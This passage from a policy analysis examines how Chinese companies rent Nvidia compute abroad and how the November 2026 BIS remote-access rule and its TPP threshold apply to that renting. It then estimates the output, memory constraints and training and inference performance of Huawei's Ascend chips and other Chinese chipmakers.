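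In October 2023, BIS closed the route of buying chips abroad by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that this requirement applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But BIS didn't specify in the 2023 rule whether "for an entity" included chips that someone else owned and rented out. Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy a Blackwell server, while a Malaysian company could import the same server and rent it to Alibaba.

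The government restricted some renting. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese customers was a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS set no limit on ordinary commercial renting, and at the same time it dropped the AI Diffusion rule, which would have put some limits on cloud access.

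Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks they probably preferred other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil (*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, National Law Review, 2026).

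### Who rented, and from whom

Press reports and officials have named several Chinese customers. The table converts their chips to H100e, assuming that the Blackwells were B200s.

| Chinese user | Provider or location | Chips | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Data centre in Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwells | 5,200 | Wall Street Journal report |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 | Reported $1.2 billion contract |
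| Alibaba and ByteDance | Megaspeed and Aolani, Malaysia | unknown | – | Press investigations |
| Moonshot AI | Thailand | unknown | – | Statement by a White House adviser |

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used its chips to train models for finance and science. Tan considers 2,300 Blackwells enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one, though that depends on which models count as frontier. Under the assumptions used earlier for 75,000 H200s, 90 days on INF Tech's chips would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 70% of the compute used to train GPT-4 and about a thirty-fifth of that used to train Grok 4.

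A contract Tencent signed in December 2025 gave it access to almost half the computing power of a full allotment of 75,000 H200s. The contract required neither a US licence nor an import permit from Beijing.

Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in summer 2026 that Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. AFP's account doesn't give the number of chips or name the provider. Will DePue's analysis of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is consistent with the claim but can't show where the chips were. The use Kratsios described would probably have been legal under the rules as BIS then enforced them.

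Megaspeed is the largest provider in these accounts and the hardest to classify, because the Singapore company ran a real rental business besides the alleged diversion, which it denies. Megaspeed and Aolani, a Malaysian provider, sell cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. Aivres, a Californian company whose Chinese parent group is on the US Entity List, shipped the two providers about $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips between April 2024 and February 2026. The trade records don't show that any of these machines reached China.

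If the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites had the same mix of models as the 50,000 it didn't find, they amounted to about 190,000 H100e, or two and a half times a 75,000-chip allotment. Nobody has published how much of this capacity Alibaba and ByteDance rented.

Alibaba also lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, through its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, and Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as security, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report. A customer that can seize its provider's business if the provider defaults on a loan has more control than an ordinary tenant. Apex was one of the six companies that joined Megaspeed on the Entity List. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

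### How much capacity Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to nine million H100 equivalents (H100e).

King's upper figure is everything that a Chinese company could in theory have rented. It starts with Epoch AI's count of chips sold by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and removes those that were not for rent:

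| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| After removing sales to China and to companies that aren't cloud providers | 16 million |
| After removing chips that cloud providers reserve for American AI developers | 11 million |
| After sorting the smaller buyers that Epoch AI groups together | 9 million |

The upper figure of nine million assumes that only Chinese developers rent AI chips, so it is a poor guide to how many they actually rent. The lower figure adds up the rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the real number is probably close to the lower figure, although unreported contracts would raise it. ChinaTalk ran a simulation and estimated about one million H100e.

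According to SemiAnalysis, ByteDance is the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle, and their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, may reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents. That is roughly 570,000 H100e in FP8, so one contract could eventually provide almost as much capacity as King's lower estimate.

King says that 670,000 H100e would raise China's computing power by more than 60%, which implies that Chinese companies own about 1.1 million. Other estimates of their holdings are higher. If they own two million, renting 670,000 would add a third, and renting one million, ChinaTalk's estimate, would add half. ChinaTalk has also estimated total Chinese demand at about 2.8 million H100e, close to its separate count of supply. A gap between the two could have shown how much Chinese companies rent, but ChinaTalk's analyst warns that both figures may be wrong by similar amounts.

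The Information reported in November that $12.4 billion of Nvidia's revenue over six months was tied to Chinese users through third countries. At the ratio that Epoch AI used for the Supermicro servers, that would buy about 700,000 H100e, matching King's lower estimate in half a year. The conversion is rough because it depends on the price of networking equipment and the share of Blackwells. Revenue also doesn't show whether a server stayed in Malaysia or went on to China. Even so, the sum is more than three times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200 sales to China in the two quarters to October.

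In May, the short seller Culper Research estimated that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, through both renting and smuggling. Nvidia's own filing puts customers in China and Hong Kong at about 9% of total revenue, according to *How Billions in Nvidia AI Power Reached China* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting by the conservative site Townhall. Both figures can be right, because Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters. The sale of a server through a Californian manufacturer counts as American revenue even if ByteDance uses the server. But Culper had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, as Cingari points out in *Huang Is Out of the Game*, and stood to gain from an alarming number.

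### What the November rule requires

BIS (2026) released an interim final rule on remote access on 15 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the seller knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies based in China access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. The same applies to companies based in Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. Several provisions widen the rule's reach:

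- **Parent companies:** A subsidiary in Singapore or Ireland counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.
- **Intermediaries:** Renting through a non-Chinese company doesn't avoid the rule if that company trains models for a Chinese one or supplies models to it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- **Linked sites:** Data centres that share computing resources and workloads as a unified whole count as one. A digital connection is enough.
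- **Later changes of use:** An operator that bought chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts giving Chinese companies more than the threshold, even if it bought the chips second-hand.

"Knowledge" of a prohibited use includes awareness that one is highly probable. A seller has to find out how a data centre checks its customers, including their ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

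The rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The seller has to report each such arrangement to BIS. The exemption matters to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, but it doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or other new content. A cluster that recommends videos and also trains a language model, even at different times, would not qualify.

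The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who will use the chips. US companies remain exempt only if the exporter files monthly reports on its shipments. WilmerHale notes that this exemption doesn't cover the remote-access threshold. An American cloud company can therefore still send Blackwells to Malaysia without a licence, unless it will rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese companies.

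Data centres that were already giving Chinese companies significant computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, so the deadline falls early in many of these contracts. The deadline may also apply to recommender systems. Katten points out that the rule's introduction gives their operators 90 days before they need a licence, which contradicts the exemption for these systems.

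### How small the threshold is

One H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them total 11.98 million, and adding one more exceeds the limit. The table shows the largest number of each chip, or of each 72-chip rack, that stays within the limit, based on TPP values from the National Law Review.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units within 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
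| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 4 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 3 |

The limit of 757 H200s is about a hundredth of the 75,000 that a company may reportedly buy under licence. The 757 chips would need roughly one megawatt of power and, under the same training assumptions as before, would take almost two and a half years to match the computation used to train GPT-4. Tencent's Japanese contract is 45 times the limit, and INF Tech's cluster is about seven times.

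At OpenAI's estimated ratio of 1,150 users per H100e, 757 H200s could support about 870,000 people. That is plenty for a start-up's first product but would meet very little of ByteDance's demand.

The threshold counts chips from different vendors together. A data centre that provides 400 H200s and 300 MI325Xs reaches 12.6 million TPP and needs a licence, although neither group would need one alone. BIS did not apply a pooled limit to the purchase licences it had approved by May. Of the limits now in force, the remote-access threshold is the closest to a pooled cap on computing power.

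Because the limit is measured in TPP, it is stricter for the newest chips. A B300's TPP reflects its FP4 speed, so the 222 B300s that fit within the limit match only about 505 H200s in FP8 speed. A customer that uses the whole limit on B300s gets a third less FP8 speed than it would with H200s.

BIS reviews applications above the threshold case by case, whereas a Chinese company that wants to buy Blackwells abroad faces a presumption of denial. If BIS approved most of these applications, renting would again be much easier than buying, but it has not yet shown how it will decide.

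### Whose access counts towards the limit

Lawyers describe the threshold in two ways. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster write that a licence is necessary when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to *companies* based in the listed countries, which suggests adding up the computing power provided to all its Chinese customers. Katten and another National Law Review (2026) article refer to access for *a company*, and Katten advises operators to track each customer group's computing power.

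Suppose ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H200s from the same data centre. Their combined 1,000 chips exceed the limit if BIS adds customers together, but each start-up is far below it if BIS counts them separately. On the stricter reading, a global cloud company whose sites all share workloads has a single allowance of 757 H200s for all its Chinese customers worldwide. The choice of reading would hardly matter to Alibaba, which would exceed the threshold on its own, but it could determine whether small developers can still rent.

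Neither reading counts the total that one customer rents from unconnected providers. A company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten such providers, for 7,000 in total, and none of them would need a licence under the threshold. It would need more than 100 providers to collect 75,000 H200s this way.

An older control makes that harder. BIS says that a licence has been required since 2023 if a Chinese company uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. This rule also covers use that falls below the TPP threshold at small sites. In a centre with 1,000 H200s, a Chinese customer renting 600 uses only 9.5 million TPP but 60% of the capacity. Each of the 100 providers would therefore need at least 1,514 H200s and enough other customers to fill half of them.

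Chips scattered across sites are also much less useful for training, and a customer that connected several sites to train one model might turn them into linked data centres under the rule. However, the providers might not know about each other, and Tan notes that customers can split training among several clusters to hide its scale. Serving users, generating training data and running small experiments don't require links between sites, so these uses could continue in many small rentals. Because large operators are more likely to have linked sites, the threshold gives Chinese customers a reason to prefer small independent providers, which are harder for BIS to check.

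BIS can notify a company that it needs a licence for particular shipments, even below the threshold, but it first has to learn that one customer is behind several contracts. The rule's reporting duties cover chip sales to the five countries and recommender arrangements, and do not create a register of who rents which chips. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main subjects of industry comments.

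Chinese companies can also get around the limit by renting chips in the United States. The National Law Review's first article explains that the rule's text doesn't cover a chip installed in Texas, because the chip hasn't been exported. Tan had warned in May that controls limited to foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America instead. They would have to accept closer surveillance, and a US cloud company might turn them away for political reasons.

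### Doubts about legal authority

BIS regulates exports, and Congress hasn't clearly given it power over cloud services. CSET's older analysis, *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, concluded that BIS's authority over such a service depended on the involvement of "U.S. persons". BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House has passed versions of the bill twice, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed new legislation, yet the agency has now acted without any.

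The rule is meant to avoid the problem by regulating the chips rather than the service. American-designed chips remain subject to US export law after they leave the country. When an operator begins to use them for a prohibited purpose, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", which it has legal authority to control, even if the chips do not move.

That argument fits a data centre that takes on a new Chinese customer, but it fits less well if the customer was there before 19 November and nothing has changed since. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licences for these operators would lift. BIS could still refuse to license future chips for an operator that ignored the deadline, and that threat may be enough to make companies that depend on each new generation of Nvidia chips comply.

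Whether past rentals were legal is also disputed. BIS says its 2023 rule already covered data centres in which a Chinese company was the main user, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review's first article calls this a retroactive prohibition that will surprise companies in China and Southeast Asia, and Morrison Foerster describes the claims as "contestable". Tan had written six months earlier that such rentals were perfectly legal. If BIS is right, some of the capacity that Chinese companies rented from providers such as Megaspeed was never lawful, though the share of each site they used isn't public.

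### Enforcement

Enforcement falls mostly to chip sellers and data centres, because BIS already struggles to police physical shipments. Customers can hide behind shell companies and disguise their location, and Tan notes that cloud companies generally don't monitor what their users run. A provider may therefore know how many chips a customer rents but not whether the customer uses them for recommendations or for a language model.

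Ownership can be hard to interpret even when it is public. Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs* describes RiCloud AI, a Californian company with a parent in Shenzhen that appears on Nvidia's list of preferred partners. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips to a Taiwanese company best known for importing whisky. At eight chips per server, the deal covers 2,400 chips and nearly 130 million TPP, almost eleven times the threshold. The US government hasn't accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing, and the article gives no evidence that a Chinese company will use the servers. A seller following the new rule would still have to ask why the importer needs so many of Nvidia's fastest Blackwell chips.

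The Commerce Department has also threatened to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The Megaspeed case shows how much the effect of a listing depends on its drafting. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying that the listing had "ZERO effect". BIS had not applied to Megaspeed the provision that brings foreign-made goods under US export law, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. McGuire probably overstates the gap, because BIS has kept a separate worldwide provision for advanced chips made abroad, and supplying such chips to Singapore and Malaysia,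 where Megaspeed operates, now requires a licence anyway.

### Nvidia and Beijing

Nvidia began limiting this business before the rule. It made many cloud companies outside China cap their business with Chinese customers, according to Townhall, which doesn't give the level of the caps. In June 2025 it put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, a month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)). Nvidia has long argued that access to American chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

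Nvidia's sales tied to Chinese users would come to about $25 billion a year if The Information's figure is right and sales continued at the same rate. Nvidia would lose less than that, because some of those sales would continue through licences, the recommender exemption and rentals below the threshold, and it could sell many of the chips to other customers.

The rule removes a source of computing power that Beijing's import permits never covered. China retaliated against a comparable measure in 2025. After Washington extended export controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese companies, Beijing imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year. Tan expects cloud controls to carry the same risk of retaliation and to push China further towards making its own chips.

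They would also make licensed H200s more valuable to Chinese companies. While a company could rent B200s in Malaysia, it had less reason to press Beijing for permission to import a slower chip. Tan therefore thinks limits on renting would strengthen Washington's bargaining position over chip sales. By the time the rule took effect, however, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. A company that loses its rented Blackwells in February can't simply order H200s to replace them, and may have to turn to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

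## Output and performance of Chinese-made chips

A developer that loses its rented Blackwells will have to wait for Huawei chips. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei admitted at its September conference that it can't meet demand. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100 equivalents. On paper, that equals almost twelve full allotments of 75,000 H200s. But about 86% of that output depends on memory that is either foreign or much slower than HBM, and the foreign stock is running out.

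### From design to finished chip

Huawei designs the Ascend, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes its logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Memory makers stack thin memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and HBM side by side on a base with very fine wiring. If this last step fails, all the good parts in the package are lost.

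SMIC's manufacturing is the main limit on the speed of Chinese-made chips. Export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia will use for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at this level, roughly the 5 to 7 nanometre class, until at least 2030.

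Yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a single defect can ruin a whole die. In an Epoch AI example, a defect density that leaves 70% of 137 mm² phone processors working leaves only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. At that density, about 18% of the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C would work, compared with 35% of the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Each chip uses two dies, so a standard wafer would supply about seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. The 70% is an assumption, and SMIC's real yields are not public, but the effect of die size on yield explains why Huawei made the newer chip's dies smaller.

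SMIC still seems to have enough capacity. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that it would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the forecast conservative. At 50 good dies per wafer, 1.5 million Ascends would need about 5,000 wafers a month. Even if the true yield were half as high, the Ascends would take a sixth of the advanced capacity forecast for 2026, though phone processors and other companies' chips compete for the rest.

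Huawei has also used foreign dies. It bought about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, and a teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies and South Korean memory. The 910C's output is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do on their own. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, warned the Senate Banking Committee that another gap in the rules might still let Chinese companies order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung. (Feith, of the Hudson Institute, favours stricter controls.)

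Packaging is a relative strength of China's chip industry. Chinese companies such as JCET have packaged chips for foreign chipmakers for decades, and US rules leave much of the equipment uncontrolled. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Ascend packages succeed.

### The memory shortage

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, before US controls on HBM took effect at the turn of 2025. Epoch AI works out what is left of them:

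- Huawei's share, at 80% of the total: 10.4 million stacks
- Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, including packaging losses: 7.6 million
- Left for 2026: 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 910Cs

Smuggled memory may have made the stockpile last longer. Epoch AI estimates the amount smuggled from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, a method it calls highly speculative. On that estimate, smuggling in 2025 left enough memory in the stockpile to make another 150,000 chips in 2026.

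The Chinese replacement for imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer. According to SemiAnalysis estimates reported by Epoch AI, CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Wafers take about five months to become finished chips, so most of the growth in 2026 won't reach Huawei's Ascend chips until 2027. Accounting for that delay and treating the forecasts as year-end rates cuts Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

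CXMT could shift more of its production to HBM, which takes less than 9% of its wafers, but its other memory is in demand too. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT in 2026. Tencent also has a long-term deal. CXMT's HBM is about two generations behind the best. Other chip designers also want it, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

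The scarcest part limits the number of finished chips. For example, the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, needs two logic dies and four HBM stacks. Suppose SMIC makes 10,000 wafers a month for it, and Chinese memory makers supply Huawei with 1.2 million stacks over the year, the amount Epoch AI's estimate implies.

| Part | Supply in a year | Needed per chip | Finished chips if 80% of packages succeed |
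|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 6 million | 2 | 2.4 million |
| HBM stacks | 1.2 million | 4 | 240,000 |

Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory limits its output to 240,000 chips, so doubling the supply of dies would not increase production. Another 400,000 memory stacks, roughly the number Epoch AI expects smugglers to bring in during 2026, would add 80,000 chips.

### Huawei's output in 2026

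Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by making half of its 2026 chips without HBM. The Ascend 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, a type of phone memory that CXMT makes in quantity. The table breaks down Epoch AI's median estimate. The H100e values use Epoch's conversion rates, about 0.5 for the 950 and 0.81 for the 910C, and add up to slightly more than its rounded total.

| Chip | Units | Memory | H100e |
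|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stock bought before the controls | 348,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Two press reports support parts of the estimate. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* cites a Bloomberg report that memory shortages could limit the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands of units. But Huawei planned the 950DT for the fourth quarter, so 320,000 units by the end of December would be a very fast start.

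Epoch AI compares the 910C with the H100 in FP16 because the 910C has no native FP8. This overstates the chip's value for training in FP8, where a developer would get only about 0.4 H100e from each 910C. At that rate, Huawei's total for the year would fall to about 715,000 H100e. The higher value is fairer for inference, because developers can convert models to INT8, an integer format that the 910C does support.

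The Institute for Progress (IFP) has a much lower estimate, cited by Feith in June, of 62,000 to 160,000 B300e from Huawei in 2026, against 6.89 million from the United States. At FP8 speeds, Huawei's range is about 140,000 to 360,000 H100e, so Epoch AI's median is almost two and a half times the top of the range. Most of the difference seems to come from what each group counts. IFP based its forecast on China's capacity to make its own logic dies and HBM. Epoch AI's chips with Chinese HBM come to 121,000 H100e, a little below IFP's range, and adding those with smuggled HBM brings the total to 161,000, within the range. The rest of Epoch AI's total consists of 910Cs built from the old stock and 950PRs that need no HBM.

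The higher count better indicates how many chips Chinese developers can buy this year, and the lower count better indicates how many Huawei can keep producing. In 2027 Huawei will have to replace 910Cs equivalent to about 350,000 H100s before its total can grow. Epoch AI expects that, with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei will produce about one million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times that much HBM would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only 11% of Nvidia's.

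The Council on Foreign Relations' claim that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output is roughly true only for the lower count. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100e. A hundred times the lower count of 121,000 would be about half of that, but a hundred times the higher count of 880,000 would be almost four times as much.

### Other Chinese chipmakers

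Huawei accounted for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made computing power that ChinaTalk counted earlier in 2026. ChinaTalk added up shipments from company reports and press accounts and used published chip speeds to convert them to H100 equivalents. Its total is 904,000, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Some of the smaller companies' figures stop in mid-2025.

| Maker | Chips to date | H100e |
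|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |

The companies other than Huawei together shipped nearly as many chips as Huawei, but their chips averaged only 0.17 H100e, about the same as an H20. Cambricon is growing fast. Cunningham estimates that it shipped 142,000 chips in 2025, which would be most of the chips it has ever sold. These companies also use different software and number formats, so a developer can't easily combine their chips in one training cluster. Cunningham suggests using them for experiments, fine-tuning and inference, which would leave the large Ascend clusters free for training.

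ChinaTalk's count excludes 2026. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will produce more computing power that year than in all the years ChinaTalk counted combined.

### Speed, memory and linked systems

Huawei's 2026 chips are about half as fast as Nvidia's H200, and the two versions of the 950 differ mainly in memory. The 960's speed is still only a target.

| Chip | FP8 speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
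|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960 (planned for 2027) | about 2,000 | 288 | – |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 |

Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, but that comparison probably uses the 950PR's FP4 speed, 2,000 trillion operations per second, and the Nvidia chips' FP8 speed. In the same format, the 950PR is half as fast as either Nvidia chip, and its memory bandwidth is about half the H100's. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950PR in FP4, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027, when Nvidia sells its next generation.

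Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in one fast network, whereas a standard Nvidia rack joins 72 Blackwells. SemiAnalysis calculates that the Huawei system delivers 300,000 trillion FP16 operations per second, almost double Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reports that it draws nearly four times as much power. Huawei said at its September conference that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, they hold about 384,000 910Cs, or roughly 60% of the 650,000 in ChinaTalk's count.

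Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to join 8,192 chips. In Nvidia's rack, all the chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time, but Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD, and traffic between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s per chip, or about 1 TB/s in each direction, which measures only each chip's own connection to the network. It hasn't published how fast data crosses from one half of the system to the other, which a developer would need to know to judge the system for training.

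China's largest known Ascend site is small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 910Bs and 910Cs totalling 81,000 H100e and has 170 megawatts of power for computing. That is about 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with 1,330 for the H200 cluster described earlier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

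### Inference on Chinese chips

Chinese chips come closest to Nvidia's in inference. Prefill, the stage that reads the user's request, needs mostly arithmetic, while decode, the stage that writes the answer, depends on memory bandwidth. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill and saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which handles decode.

Cunningham estimates that one GB300, the rack version of Nvidia's B300, serves as many tokens as about three Ascend 950DTs, at roughly the same energy per token. The older 910C uses about three times as much energy per token. These figures are modeled rather than measured, and they assume software well adapted to the Ascend chips.

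DeepSeek is the best-documented user of Chinese-made chips. In April 2026 it released a preview of its V4 model, which it said it had optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips. Cunningham calculates that the 16,000 Huawei chips DeepSeek reportedly received could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with the smaller version of V4, or 3 to 5 trillion with the larger one. Paid demand is probably 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The chips could therefore handle most of DeepSeek's paid traffic if customers mainly used the smaller version, but the estimate excludes the free chat service.

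DeepSeek now wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is about 81,000 H100e, slightly more than a full allotment of H200s and as much as all of Horinger. The order is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Outlook Business reports that it could take more than a year to fill, and that DeepSeek plans to use the chips to run models and has no current plan to train on them.

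### Training on Chinese chips

The strongest documented case is LongCat 2.0, a language model from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery and services company. Meituan said in June that it had trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Cunningham estimates the size of the run with a standard approximation:

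6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion training tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan's training run used half the compute usually estimated for GPT-4. Its cluster probably needed about 33 days, while 75,000 H200s would finish the same run in less than five days under the assumptions used earlier. Meituan didn't name the chip but said it had less memory than the 80 GB of an Nvidia H800, which rules out the 910C and suggests it was the 910B or something similar.

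Meituan had to design much of the model around the hardware. It reduced how much text the model examines at each step, moved some of the work from calculation to memory, and divided the training among the chips in six different ways. It also built checks for random memory errors. Meituan says the run finished without having to return to an earlier saved state, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. It hasn't published how long the run took or what share of the chips' peak speed it reached. Independent tests rank LongCat with small American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The run shows that large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, but it provides little evidence about whether such training can produce a leading model.

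DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training of a later model, V4. That could mean the later stages of training, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the scores they receive. Those stages resemble inference and suit Huawei's chips better, so the Reuters report doesn't establish that DeepSeek did V4's initial training on Ascends.

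Bloomberg reported in September that DeepSeek would keep the 950DTs for inference, while an AFP article published by The Korea Times in November says that DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips. Both could be true if DeepSeek trains on the 960 or other Ascend chips. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says in the same article that Chinese companies still train their models on the best Nvidia chips. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told AFP that training on Chinese chips "usually takes more time and more engineering".

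Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days (range 33 to 146) to repeat the main training run of Moonshot's Kimi K3, while the same number of GB300s would need five. The Ascend estimate assumes the chips run at 30% of their peak speed, which Huawei reported for a well-tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends, before counting time lost to failures. The K3 figure is uncertain because Moonshot hasn't said how much text it trained on, so Cunningham uses LongCat's total instead.

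Each Ascend 950DT would do an estimated one third of the useful training work of an H200, although it has half the peak speed. The H200 estimate leaves out time lost to failures, so the real gap may be narrower. A company replacing 75,000 H200s for training would need 150,000 to 225,000 950DTs, or roughly half to two thirds of Huawei's expected output of them in 2026. Huawei might be able to supply that many to one large customer, but not to several.

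### Beijing's push for domestic chips

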